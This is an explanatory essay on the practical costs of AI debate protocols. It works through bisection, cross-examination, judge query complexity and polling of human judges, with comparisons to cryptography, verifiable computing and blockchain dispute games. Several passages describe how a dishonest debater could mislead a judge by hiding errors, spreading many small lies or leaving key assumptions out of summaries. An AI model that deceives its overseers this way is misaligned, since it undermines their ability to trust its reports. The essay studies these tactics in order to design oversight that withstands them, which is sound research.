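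Their result also has a size condition, which comes from a theorem about multiplying a table of N rows and D columns by one of D rows and N columns when only some entries of the product matter. The main version of this theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸, so if D is 16, the first table must have at least 4.7 × 10²¹ rows. The authors chose some details, including the exponent 18, to keep the explanation simple, and they left out slightly faster algorithms that were much more complicated. The constants in a proof are an upper limit on what a method needs, and a more careful version could need far less.

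The result matters to theory because theorists had based so much work on the hypothesis. They connect problems by reductions, which turn a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. While 3SUM seemed hard, a reduction from 3SUM to another problem was evidence that the other problem was hard too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams instead use the reductions to get fast algorithms. Their new method for multiplying tables speeds up many problems at once, including versions of the knapsack problem and the comparison of tree-shaped structures such as folded RNA.

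Other problems lose the evidence that they were hard, though they don't get a faster algorithm. For example, it is now an open question whether some algorithm can find three points on a common line, among n points in the plane, in substantially fewer than n² steps. These conclusions are about exponents. An algorithm with exponent 1.9992 refutes the 3SUM hypothesis as fully as one with exponent 1.5 would have, whatever the constants.

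### How far to trust a growth rate

In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed using polynomial time to define which problems computers can feasibly solve. Under the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, a problem is feasible exactly when it is in P. The examples with 2¹⁰⁰⁰·n and n¹⁰⁰⁰ show that this can't be literally right, but most theorists accept it as a working rule, with good reason.

One reason is that P hardly depends on the type of computer. A Turing machine, the simple model theorists usually use, moves along a tape one cell at a time, while an ordinary computer can jump to any place in its memory. But the Turing machine can imitate the ordinary computer with at most a cubic slowdown, so both solve the same problems in polynomial time. Polynomial algorithms also combine well, because one that calls another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time. These properties make P a stable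 object of study, but they come from ignoring differences that matter a great deal at a fixed size, such as a cubic slowdown that can turn a million steps into 10¹⁸.

For someone with a practical question, the thesis's track record is better evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when people can solve a problem for all the inputs they care about, it is usually because someone has found a polynomial-time algorithm that runs on current hardware. Aaronson adds that the gaps between complexity classes are usually too wide for constants to close. He compares them to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

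Aaronson concedes that a statement about growth need not logically imply anything about the sizes people care about. But he argues that absurd constants are rare enough in practice to treat asymptotic behaviour as "having explanatory force until proven otherwise". He also asks critics to make predictions that could turn out to be false. Someone who expects quantum computers never to be useful, for example, may predict that their overheads will always cancel their advantage. By the same standard, someone who dismisses the debate theorems as irrelevant to real questions should be able to say which overhead is too large.

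The essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that two agents can face the same growth rate and still differ enormously in performance. The essay responds to the argument that AI can't do much better than people because the important problems are NP-hard for both. Careful programming and specialised chips can speed up a computation by several orders of magnitude, and complexity classes leave out such speedups by design. A simple algorithm with a worse growth rate also often beats a sophisticated one on the inputs programmers have, so they measure how fast both run.

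Growth rates can also make a problem look harder than it is. Every known algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, takes exponential time in the worst case. Yet people have solved a problem with 85,900 cities exactly and found a route through 1.9 million places that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible.

Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan popularised the name "galactic algorithms" for methods that outperform the alternatives only at input sizes nobody will ever meet. The new method for 3SUM is one, at least in its present form. This is compatible with Aaronson's claim, because the track record he relies on is mostly of algorithms that people went on to use and improve. New methods often have constants that nobody has yet tried to reduce. Most debate protocols are still at this stage, so experience with mature algorithms is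 only weak evidence that the protocols' constants are reasonable. It is better to work out the constants, which other fields have shown is possible.

### Theorems that come with numbers

A proof that a problem is hard can also leave open the input size at which the problem becomes impractical. If every algorithm for a problem needs at least cⁿ steps and c is only slightly above 1, the problem might become impractical only for very long inputs. Stockmeyer and Meyer ruled this out for one problem in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*. They obtained the result in 1974, when theorists already had exponential lower bounds for several problems but had not carefully worked out the input size at which any of those problems became impractical.

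The problem is to decide whether formulas about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers are true. The formulas use "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". They are written in a language of 63 symbols, so each symbol can be encoded in six bits, and a formula of 610 symbols takes 3,660 bits. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that any circuit that correctly decides all formulas up to this length has more than 10¹²⁵ logic gates. Even with gates the size of protons, such a circuit would not fit in the observable universe. Letting the circuit use randomness and answer wrongly up to a third of the time barely helps, because the same bound holds at 614 symbols.

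The bound is on the number of gates rather than running time because a table of answers is quick to use, but a circuit needs gates to store it. The bound still applies only to a circuit that handles every formula of a fixed length, and it implies nothing about any single formula.

The proof uses the fact that most yes-or-no functions of m bits need circuits almost as large as a complete table of their values. A short formula in the logical language can define one of these hard functions and express its value on any input. A small circuit for deciding formulas would therefore also compute the hard function, which no small circuit can do. To get a number from this argument, Stockmeyer and Meyer had to write the formula economically and count its symbols. They remarked that a length of 610,000 would have been much less striking than 610.

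Their problem is much harder than anything in PSPACE. For problems in NP, the best lower bounds they could cite in 2002 for unrestricted circuits were about 3n gates, or roughly 11,000 gates for an input of 3,660 bits. Any computer can evaluate a circuit of that size, so it is very difficult to prove that a judge working alone would fail on questions of a realistic size. It is easier to work out what resources a debate would need, because that means counting what a known procedure uses.

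Cryptographers do this kind of counting because they must choose the length of a key. A typical security proof turns any attack on a system into a solution to a problem believed to be hard. In its asymptotic form, the theorem guarantees only that the conversion takes polynomial time. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway promoted an alternative they called concrete security. A concrete theorem starts with an attacker who runs for time t, makes q queries and succeeds with probability ε, and gives explicit formulas for how long the resulting solver runs and how often it succeeds.

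A 1996 analysis of one type of digital signature shows why exact formulas matter. The proof turns an attacker who forges signatures into a solver for a hard problem. The solver's chance of success is roughly the attacker's divided by the number of hash values the attacker computes. Suppose the hard problem takes about 2¹²⁸ steps to solve and the attacker computes 2⁶⁰ hash values. The proof then guarantees only that forging a signature takes about 2⁶⁸ steps. The lost factor of 2⁶⁰ is polynomial in the attacker's effort, so an asymptotic theorem would not show it, yet it removes almost half of the 128 bits of security.

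Cryptographers call a reduction with a large loss of this kind loose, or non-tight. Koblitz and Menezes (2006), in *Another Look at "Provable Security". II*, used a series of examples to show how hard security reductions can be to interpret. Sometimes the loss is only a weakness of the proof and the system is as secure as if the reduction were tight, but this is not always the case.

Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2012), in *Another look at tightness*, studied message authentication codes, short tags that two parties compute with a shared secret key to show that nobody has altered a message. A natural security proof for a system with many users loses a factor equal to the number of users. This loss can correspond to a real attack, in which an attacker obtains tags on the same message from a million users and then tries keys until one reproduces any of the tags. If the keys have 80 bits,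 the attacker needs about 2⁶⁰ attempts to find some user's key, instead of the 2⁸⁰ needed for one chosen user. Designers who ignore the loss when they choose a key length get less security than they wanted.

In the sequel *Another look at tightness II*, Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) complained that leading researchers often failed to take large gaps of this kind seriously, even for protocols of practical importance. If such factors are easy to overlook in a field where people deploy what they prove, the same is probably true in the theory of debate.

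### The falling cost of checkable proofs

Verifiable computing is a close precedent for debate because it also began with theorems about a weak checker and a powerful, untrusted machine. *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (Setty, Blumberg and Walfish, 2011) describes the aim as letting one computer ask another to run a program and then check the result without running the program itself.

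The method starts by turning the program into a circuit. The untrusted machine, called the prover, runs the circuit and records the value on every wire. Reading this record would take the checker as long as running the program, so the prover encodes it as a much longer string that spreads the effects of any error across its whole length. The checker then inspects a few randomly chosen places. Theorists call the encoded string a probabilistically checkable proof, and in the early 1990s they showed that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits from it, however long the computation. Later refinements reduced this number to three.

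For many years nobody could use these results. Walfish and Blumberg (2015), in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, report that the proofs would have taken thousands of years to generate and check, and that storing them would have taken more bits than there are atoms in the universe. Vu, Setty and colleagues, in *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation*, call a naive implementation of the theory "ludicrously expensive". Performance then improved quickly, and by 2015 researchers were commonly reporting trillion-fold speedups over the naive protocols.

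Walfish and Blumberg compared several systems on multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices. An ordinary computer did this in 3.5 milliseconds with rounded arithmetic and in 103 milliseconds with exact arithmetic. Seven of the systems let the checker verify one product in 10 to 36 milliseconds, not counting preparation, which is faster than exact multiplication but slower than rounded multiplication. For m-by-m matrices, the work of checking grows like m² and that of multiplying like m³. If the fastest checking time, 10 milliseconds, and the rounded multiplication time grow at these rates, checking becomes faster than rounded multiplication once the matrices have about 370 rows.

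A system called Ginger needed about a day of preparatory computing before the checker could verify anything, and it saved time overall only after 980,000 products. TinyRAM, which could handle a much wider range of programs, would have needed about nine months of preparation and 265 million products before it saved time. These crossover points are in the number of questions, not their size. Someone with only one question would never recover the time spent on a long preparation, however fast each later check would be.

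The prover did far more work than the checker. It typically needed several orders of magnitude more computation than running the program, although one design for highly regular computations reduced the factor to between 10 and 100. Walfish and Blumberg called the systems of the time "basically toys". Their figures are now old. *Verifiable Compute*, an overview by the investment fund Archetype, reports that families of proof systems introduced between 2016 and 2021 reduced the computation needed for proofs by further orders of magnitude.

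Several kinds of improvement brought the costs down:

- **Better growth rates.** Archetype describes a 2012 refinement that cut the prover's time in one protocol from the fourth power of the size to little more than the size itself. For a circuit with a million gates, that is roughly the difference between 10²⁴ steps and 20 million.
- **More compact descriptions.** Early protocols described a program as a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates. Later ones used equations between numbers, which often describe the same program far more briefly.
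- **Proofs that nobody writes out.** In 2007 Ishai and co-authors found a way for the prover to commit to a proof and answer questions about it without ever producing the whole string.
- **Reuse.** Some systems spread the cost of preparation over a batch of inputs, and later ones over every future run of the same program.
- **Exploiting repetition.** When a computation consists of many similar blocks, the prover can avoid a great deal of work.

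Most of these improvements apply only to fully formal tasks. The checker must know the program, and a compiler must turn every step into gates or equations. Compact descriptions and commitments to unwritten proofs both depend on the algebra of those equations. Even memory access was once a serious obstacle. In one early system, it took tens of thousands of times as much work as basic arithmetic.

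A debate about whether the server routine handled a request as its users would want contains steps that nobody knows how to write as equations. Alice could still prove the formal parts with little work, such as that the routine produces a certain output for a certain request, and leave only the question about the users' wishes to a person. Reuse and repetition also don't obviously depend on algebra. The same instructions and training for judges can serve many debates, and people may be able to judge many similar steps together.

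An AI model is a program, so a proof can show that a particular model predicted a person would approve of a step. The proof is equally valid when the prediction is wrong, so it doesn't remove the need for the person.

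## How many rounds a debate needs

The number of rounds is the easiest of a debate's requirements to calculate, because the protocol specifies what happens in each round. Suppose, as in Irving and colleagues' example, that a judge wants to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Testing whether one number is prime is easy, but the judge can't test all of the roughly 10³⁰ numbers in that range.

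### Bisecting a prime count

Alice states how many primes there are in the whole range and in each half of it. The judge checks that the counts for the two halves add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names such a half. Alice then states a count for each half of that half, and they continue until a single number is left. Her count for this number is 0 or 1, and the judge checks it by testing whether the number is prime.

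Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Round | Alice's counts | True counts | Range Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
| 3 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 4 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but she couldn't remove it, because the judge checks every sum. If her total had been right, she could have won by giving true counts, whichever halves Bob chose.

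Each round halves the range, so numbers below 2ⁿ take n rounds. For 2¹⁰⁰ that means 100 rounds, and the judge does one addition in each and one primality test at the end. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite, from 1987, takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which here is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. At 2²⁰⁰, the number of rounds doubles to 200, while the number of steps is squared to about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion steps a second would take 13 days for the smaller count and 40 trillion years for the larger.

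Mathematicians have since found simpler methods, but none with a smaller exponent. Hirsch, Kessler and Mendlovic (2022), in *Computing π(N)*, gave an elementary algorithm that takes roughly √N steps, while earlier elementary algorithms took roughly N^(2/3). *A Note on Algorithms for Computing pₙ* (2025) describes √N as the best growth rate of both main approaches. But its more precise bound multiplies √N by (log N)^(5/2), which is about 40,000 at N = 2¹⁰⁰.

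The largest count in the records of primecount, a prime-counting program, is of the primes up to 10²⁹, or about 2⁹⁶. Kim Walisch and David Baugh finished it in February 2022. Record computations like this often take weeks or months, but a debate about the result would take 97 rounds, which a computer could judge almost instantly. The example with 2¹⁰⁰ is just beyond this record, and the one with 2²⁰⁰ is far out of reach.

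Walisch and Baugh ran each record computation twice with different settings, to guard against bugs and hardware faults. Such errors happen. According to OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, one published count of the primes below 10²³ was wrong by 14,037,804. If the people who published it had debated someone with the right count, 77 rounds would have been enough to find one number they had miscounted.

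The debate saves work only for the judge. Alice needs a correct count at every midpoint, and so does Bob, or he can't tell which half contains the error. He also has to choose that half in every round. If Alice's lie affects only one number and Bob has a 1% chance of choosing incorrectly in each round, he gets through 100 rounds without a mistake only 37% of the time.

### Fixed and growing numbers of rounds

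The difference between a fixed and a polynomial number of rounds separates the polynomial hierarchy from PSPACE, but it disappears when all questions are the same size. Suppose one rule allows 100 rounds for every question and another allows n rounds for an n-bit range. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the two rules produce the same debates. They differ only at other sizes. For numbers below 2²⁰⁰, for example, the first rule ends the debate with 2¹⁰⁰ numbers still in dispute, while the second allows another 100 rounds.

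Someone with a question of one size can instead choose between more rounds and longer statements. Alice can divide the disputed range into more than two parts and state a count for each, and Bob then names one part. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the options include these:

| Parts per round | Rounds | Counts Alice states in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 32 | 20 | 640 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10,240 |
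| about a million (2²⁰) | 5 | about 5 million |
| about 10¹⁵ (2⁵⁰) | 2 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

With 20 rounds instead of 100, Alice has to state only about three times as many counts. With two rounds, she has to state about as many counts as the 1987 method takes steps, and the judge has to add them all up.

The growth rates describe the same trade-off. With k rounds, Alice needs about 2^(n/k) parts in each. If k stays at 10, this is 1,024 parts for n = 100, about a million for n = 200 and 2¹⁰⁰ for n = 1,000. This grows faster than any polynomial in n, so this method needs more rounds as n grows. But if n is fixed at 100, ten rounds are practical. For a particular debate, the useful question is therefore how long each statement has to be, not whether the number of rounds is "constant" or "polynomial".

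### Rounds and memory for any computation

Theorem 5.1 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues extends bisection from counting to any computation with limited memory. Suppose a program answers the questions in some problem within T steps, using S bits of memory, and may ask for human judgements along the way. The theorem provides a debate protocol in which

- the debaters exchange O(log T) rounds of messages,
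- the judge works for O(S log T) steps and asks for a fixed number of human judgements, and
- an honest debater works for O(T log T) steps, roughly the work of running the program.

The debaters repeatedly halve the program's run, as in the proof of the PSPACE theorem, so one step is left after log₂ T rounds. Alice writes out the program's complete state at each midpoint. The judge checks that each state has the right form and that the last step is correct. Checking that step may require asking a person one question.

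The constants in this protocol are small enough to tabulate. The judge receives one state per round, so the total material is the number of rounds times the size of a state. The last column gives the time a person would need to read all of it at 250 words a minute, if the states were English text with six bytes to a word.

| Steps in the computation | Size of the state | Rounds | Material for the judge | Reading time |
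|---|---|---|---|---|
| a million (server routine) | 2 kilobytes | 20 | 40 kilobytes | 27 minutes |
| a billion | 1 megabyte | 30 | 30 megabytes | 330 hours |
| a trillion | 1 megabyte | 40 | 40 megabytes | 440 hours |
| a trillion | 1 gigabyte | 40 | 40 gigabytes | 51 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 megabyte | 60 | 60 megabytes | 670 hours |

Making the computation a thousand times longer adds only ten rounds, but the amount the judge has to check grows in proportion to the size of the state. In a debate about a long computation, most of the work therefore comes from the size of the state rather than the number of rounds.

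Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare their result with the best known proof system that has one untrusted prover and no human judgements. The checker's time in that system grows as S² times a power of log T. If S is one megabyte, or about 8 million bits, then S² is about 6 × 10¹³. For a computation of a trillion steps, this is more than the number of steps in the computation, even without the logarithmic factors and the hidden constant. The corresponding figure for debate, S log₂ T, is about 3 × 10⁸.

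### Shorter games through algebra

*Making games short* (Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian, 1997) looks for ways to reduce the number of rounds in a setting that, like debate, has two competing provers and a polynomial-time judge. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it gives protocols for PSPACE with fewer rounds than standard single-prover proofs can achieve.

The result assumes that both provers have unlimited computing power, and it relies on algebraic techniques that need a complete formal description of the task. The usual technique replaces logical operations with arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "a and b" becomes a × b, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. The judge can then ask for the formula's value when a is 5 or 17. These inputs have no logical meaning, but asking about them is very effective at exposing lies. A person's opinion can't be extended in this way, because nothing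 determines what the server's reviewer would say if one of the bits describing a request were 17.

For a single question, the reduction in rounds would also be modest. Bisection needs only 40 rounds for a trillion steps, or four if Alice gives 1,000 intermediate states at a time. Fewer rounds would help most where each exchange is slow and the states are too large to send many at once.

### Dispute games between computers

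Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum implemented a way to settle disputes between computers, called refereed delegation, for programs on ordinary x86 processors. A client with a weak computer sends the same program to two or more servers. If their answers agree, the client accepts the answer. If they differ, the client referees while the servers use bisection to find the first step at which their runs diverge. The client then executes only that step. The client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest.

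The servers send the referee short hashes of their states instead of the full states. If two states differ in even one bit, their hashes almost certainly differ too, so the referee can find where the runs diverge by comparing hashes.

To check the last step, the referee needs the few pieces of memory that the step uses, and proof that they belong to the state whose hash the server sent. A Merkle tree provides this proof. The server divides the memory into blocks, hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. A megabyte contains 2¹⁵ blocks of 32 bytes. To reveal one block, the server sends it with the 15 hashes needed to recompute the final hash, about 500 bytes in total.

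For the computation with a trillion steps and a one-megabyte state, the referee reads 40 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,280 bytes. If the last step uses three blocks, the referee reads another 1,500 bytes or so, for a total of about 3 kilobytes instead of 40 megabytes. But the guarantee is weaker, because a server that could find two states with the same hash could cheat the referee, whereas Theorem 5.1 holds against a liar with unlimited computing power.

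Blockchains use dispute games of this kind to protect large sums of money. Ethereum is a public blockchain on which computation is expensive, so networks called optimistic rollups execute transactions elsewhere and post only the results to it. Anyone can challenge a result before it becomes final. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025) report in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* that the three leading rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, together secured more than $30 billion in February 2025.

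*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes the dispute protocol that Arbitrum first deployed in 2020 as not much different from refereed delegation. One party defends a result and gives a hash of the midpoint state, and the other picks a half to challenge. In practice, the defender gives several evenly spaced hashes at once and the parties swap roles after each move, which reduces the number of rounds. Each party has a clock, as in chess, and loses if its time runs out.

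On 12 February 2025 Arbitrum replaced this protocol with BoLD (Bounded Liquidity Delay). According to Arbitrum's *BoLD* documentation, a disputed result can cover up to 2²⁶ blocks of transactions, and each block can take up to 2⁴² steps to process. The parties first halve the range of blocks until one is left. They then find the disputed "big step" among up to 2¹⁹ in that block, and finally the disputed small step among up to 2²³ in that big step. A dispute of the maximum size takes 68 halvings to find one step among about 3 × 10²⁰. A program on Ethereum then executes that step to determine which party is right. Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* replays such searches from a test network.

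The three levels save computation. In BoLD, parties commit to every intermediate state in the range under dispute, and hashing the state after each of 2⁴² steps would take about 4.4 trillion hashes for one block. With levels, a party computes the fine-grained hashes only for the small stretch that the dispute has reached.

A result becomes final if nobody challenges it for 6.4 days. This limit has little to do with the number of rounds. Alvarez and colleagues say that an honest party in the original protocol needed only several hours to make all its moves. The rest of the time is a margin in case an attacker stops those moves from reaching Ethereum. Berger and colleagues explain that the major rollups chose roughly a week because the Ethereum community expects to notice and defeat a strong censorship attack within seven days.

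The number of rounds in one dispute also doesn't limit the total delay when many parties can take part. Under the original protocol, an attacker could pay accomplices to defend the correct result and lose on purpose, as slowly as possible. With N deposits, the attacker could delay the outcome by roughly 2N challenge periods. BoLD prevents this by making each party commit to the whole history of the computation at the start. Each halving then has only one answer that fits the commitment, so any honest party can take over if the original defender gives up. A dispute ends within two challenge periods, however many false claims the attacker files. A two-debater AI debate avoids the accomplice problem, but BoLD's solution depends on each midpoint having exactly one correct state.

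### Disputes about machine learning

Refereed delegation also works for training and running AI models, as Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) show in *Verde*. A client pays several companies to run the same training job and uses a dispute game if the resulting models differ. The state now includes all the model's parameters, which can take up many gigabytes. Hashing the state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so the companies don't do it after every training step.

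The companies record hashes at widely spaced checkpoints and send them all to the referee, who finds the first hash that differs. They then rerun only the disputed stretch, with closer checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints per exchange, three exchanges are enough to find one step among a million, whereas halving would take 20. Each company repeats just over 1% of the original training, but the stored checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model take up a few terabytes. With 20 checkpoints, each company repeats between 5% and 6% of the training, and storage falls to a few hundred gigabytes.

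One training step is still too much work for the referee, so the companies also compare hashes for the individual operations within it, such as multiplying two matrices. The referee repeats only the first operation whose results differ, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The main difficulty is that two honest companies can get different results. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add numbers in different orders. A difference in the last digit changes the entire hash, and the referee would treat the mismatch as evidence of cheating. Arun and colleagues solve this by fixing the order of operations, which slows the computation. On one type of chip, training a model with a billion parameters took 67% longer. Training a much smaller model took about four times as long, because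 the fixed order left more of the chip idle.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the total overhead is less than a factor of ten when at least two companies do the same work. They estimate that cryptographic proofs, which need only one company, have an overhead of at least 10,000 times the work of running the program.

### Bisecting an argument in prose

Irving and colleagues suggest that bisection can also shorten arguments in ordinary language. If an argument is long because each step depends on the one before, Alice can state the conclusion of its first half, and Bob can choose which half to discuss. In principle, 20 rounds would be enough for an argument with a million steps.

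Software can help a human judge with part of this. It can store everything Alice writes and carry it forward unchanged, so the judge doesn't have to read the midpoints that the debate has moved past. It can also confirm that a passage she quotes appears in a document. This check matters because, as Irving and colleagues point out, debaters can use material too large for the judge to read only if they can't lie about the parts they reveal.

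But the person still has to read the last two states. A computer can check a single step by reading a few blocks of memory, because the definition of the step determines which blocks matter. When the server's reviewer checks whether a claim follows from earlier ones, any of the earlier claims might matter. For example, an exception on page 3 could undermine a conclusion on page 40. If each state is a megabyte of text, reading the last two takes about 22 hours. For the reviewer to finish in an hour, each state could be at most 7,500 words long.

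A prose summary of the first half of an argument can also leave out something that matters to the second half. The complete state of a computer contains everything that can affect the rest of the run, so the referee can judge the second half of the run without knowing about the first. But if Alice omits a false assumption from her summary, the second half of her argument may still look sound on its own.

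Hashes can't show whether two statements mean the same thing. Honest debaters can describe the same intermediate conclusion in different words, and the hashes won't match. Arun and colleagues could make chips add in the same order, but nobody has a rule that gives every stage of an argument exactly one correct wording. So Bob has to judge whether what Alice wrote is true instead of just comparing her text with his own, and if they disagree, a person has to decide.

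## How many human judgements a debate needs

Asking people for judgements is slow and expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She gives an AI system a plan: search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a specified statistical analysis on those trials.

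Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw takes judgement. Suppose the search finds 3,000 studies and the plan includes two such questions about each. People would need 100 hours to answer all 6,000 at a minute each. An AI system could predict their answers instead, but then the researcher would have to trust 6,000 predictions. A debate is meant to make those predictions trustworthy while people answer only a few of the questions.

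### A judge who never errs

If every question has one correct answer and anyone asked will give it, one human judgement is enough. Alice carries out the whole plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of each human answer. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong. If that step is a prediction, a person answers the question; otherwise, a computer checks the step. Alice wins if the step is correct.

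If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by carrying out the plan himself. If her conclusion is true and she has followed the plan, there is no wrong step for him to find.

This method is called cross-examination. By Theorem 5.3 of the doubly-efficient debate paper, for a plan with T steps and questions of l bits, each debater works for O(T log T) steps, the judge works for O(l log T) steps, and the number of human judgements doesn't depend on T. Unlike in bisection, the judge reads only the parts of the transcript relevant to the disputed step.

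The idea comes from *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in late 2019. Cross-examination in general also lets a debater question separate copies of the opponent that can't communicate. If a computation is too long to write out, Bob can ask one copy of Alice about one step and another copy about the next. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so it is hard for them to keep a false story consistent. With a language model, this only requires running the model again without the earlier messages. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems in which every yes-answer has a certificate that a computer can check in exponential time.

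### How many bits the judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits the judge reads from the input and the transcript. The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function f of n bits is the smallest number of bits that lets some judge always reach the right verdict under optimal play. The definition doesn't limit the length of the debate or the debaters' computing power. If a circuit with m gates computes f, the judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits.

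To prove this, let Alice argue that the answer is 0. She writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob then gives the number of one gate. He picks a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or the output gate if Alice has given it the value 1. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ m bits, and then three more bits, which are Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. If the answer really is 0, Alice can write the true values and Bob can't find a fault. If the answer is 1, she has to either give the output gate the value 1 or write a wrong value somewhere.

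| Gates in the circuit | Bits the judge reads | Transcript Alice writes |
|---|---|---|
| a million | 23 | 125 kilobytes |
| 10¹² | 43 | 125 gigabytes |
| 10¹⁸ | 63 | 125 petabytes |

If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must also read at least log₂ n bits. A judge who reads b bits, choosing each one after seeing the previous ones, has fewer than 2ᵇ different places to look across all possible debates, and every input bit must be one of those places. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

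The paper concludes that for inputs of a million bits "verification requires only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. But log₂ of a million is 19.9, so 20 is the lower limit. The upper limit depends on how much work the judge would do in an ordinary debate. For a problem in PSPACE, the debaters first hold such a debate. Alice then writes out the computation the judge would use to decide it, and Bob points to a faulty gate in that computation. The three rows of the table cover judge circuits of n, n² and n³ gates, for which the judge reads 23, 43 and 63 bits respectively. A hidden constant factor of 1,000 adds another ten bits.

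So the remark's estimate is too low by a factor of two or three for some problems, which hardly matters because 63 bits is only the length of an eight-letter word. The estimate fails badly only for problems outside PSPACE/poly, the version of PSPACE with advice. The paper proves that PSPACE/poly contains exactly the problems for which the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits. Most functions of a million bits have no short description, and counting the possible judges shows that in a debate about one of them, the judge would have to read more than 999,900 bits.

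It is very hard to prove that a particular problem needs more than the minimum. If some problem in NP needed log₂ n + 6 bits, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates, but the best lower bound anyone has proved for circuits of this type is about 5n.

Bits are a poor measure of human effort, though. Most of the bits in the table only give the location of the disputed gate, which software can look up. In the caffeine debate, 13 bits are enough to pick out one of the 6,000 answers, but the person then has to read the relevant study, which might take 20 minutes.

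### Checking without an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether the judge could do without Bob. They doubt that two AI systems will always be equally capable and that one of them will be truthful, both of which debate requires.

In general the judge can't rely on checking only a few answers. If the plan's result depends on every answer, Alice can falsify just one of the 6,000, and a judge who doesn't know which one has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the plan is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers change. They think this is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few odd answers could overturn isn't very meaningful. The judge can then check answers at random, and the number of human judgements grows roughly like 1/ε.

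Suppose the caffeine result would stay the same even if any 60 of the answers, 1% of the total, were wrong. Alice then has to falsify more than 60 answers to reverse it. If the judge checks 460 answers at random, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 1%. The full protocol needs further checks because Alice could also lie about which questions the plan asks. Those checks require a formal description of the plan.

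Bob reduces the 460 judgements to one by pointing to a false answer. He can also do this when the plan isn't robust, which is when random checks help least.

### When people disagree

People often disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by treating each human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Each question then has some probability of a yes, such as 75%, so the plan's result is random too. They assume that if people carried out the plan, the result would be correct at least two thirds of the time.

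Alice can no longer predict each answer with certainty, so she states probabilities. For each question in the caffeine plan, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a person would call the study flawed, say 3/4.
2. Alice and Bob jointly draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each supplies a number without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
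3. If the result is at most 3/4, the transcript records the answer "flawed", and otherwise "not flawed".
4. Bob either accepts Alice's probability, in which case they go on to the next question, or challenges it.
5. If he challenges it, the judge puts the question to r people. Bob wins if the share who answer "flawed" is too far from 3/4, and otherwise Alice wins.

If Bob never challenges, the judge accepts whatever result the transcript reaches. A debate contains at most one poll, because a challenge ends it.

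The joint draw stops Alice from choosing the answers. Without it, she could state honest probabilities and still drop the studies that count against her claim.

Alice might also tell many small lies. If she shifts every probability by one percentage point, a poll on any one question may not reveal it, but the shifts could add up over 6,000 questions. The *sensitivity* K limits their total effect. A plan has sensitivity K if changing people's answer probabilities by at most e, on every question at once, changes the probability of the final result by at most K·e. K is never much larger than the number of steps, T.

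Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare two ways of summarising a population's yes-or-no answers. One is the average, where small errors in the answers cause only a small error in the result, so K is 1. The other is whether the number of yes-answers is odd, which a single changed answer reverses. For this second summary, K is as large as the number of people if their answers are almost certain.

Theorem 6.2 states that a debate about a plan with sensitivity K needs O(K²) human judgements, however long the plan is, and reaches the right verdict with probability at least 3/5. When K doesn't grow with T, this bound is constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the result in their conference slides as "only O(1) queries to human judgement". The slides also list tight bounds on the precise number of queries as a challenge for debate theory.

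### The constant in the published protocol

The published protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and has the judge poll r = 192·d²·ln 100 people. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. If each answer takes a minute and a person works 2,000 hours a year, one poll takes about 166 person-years of work.

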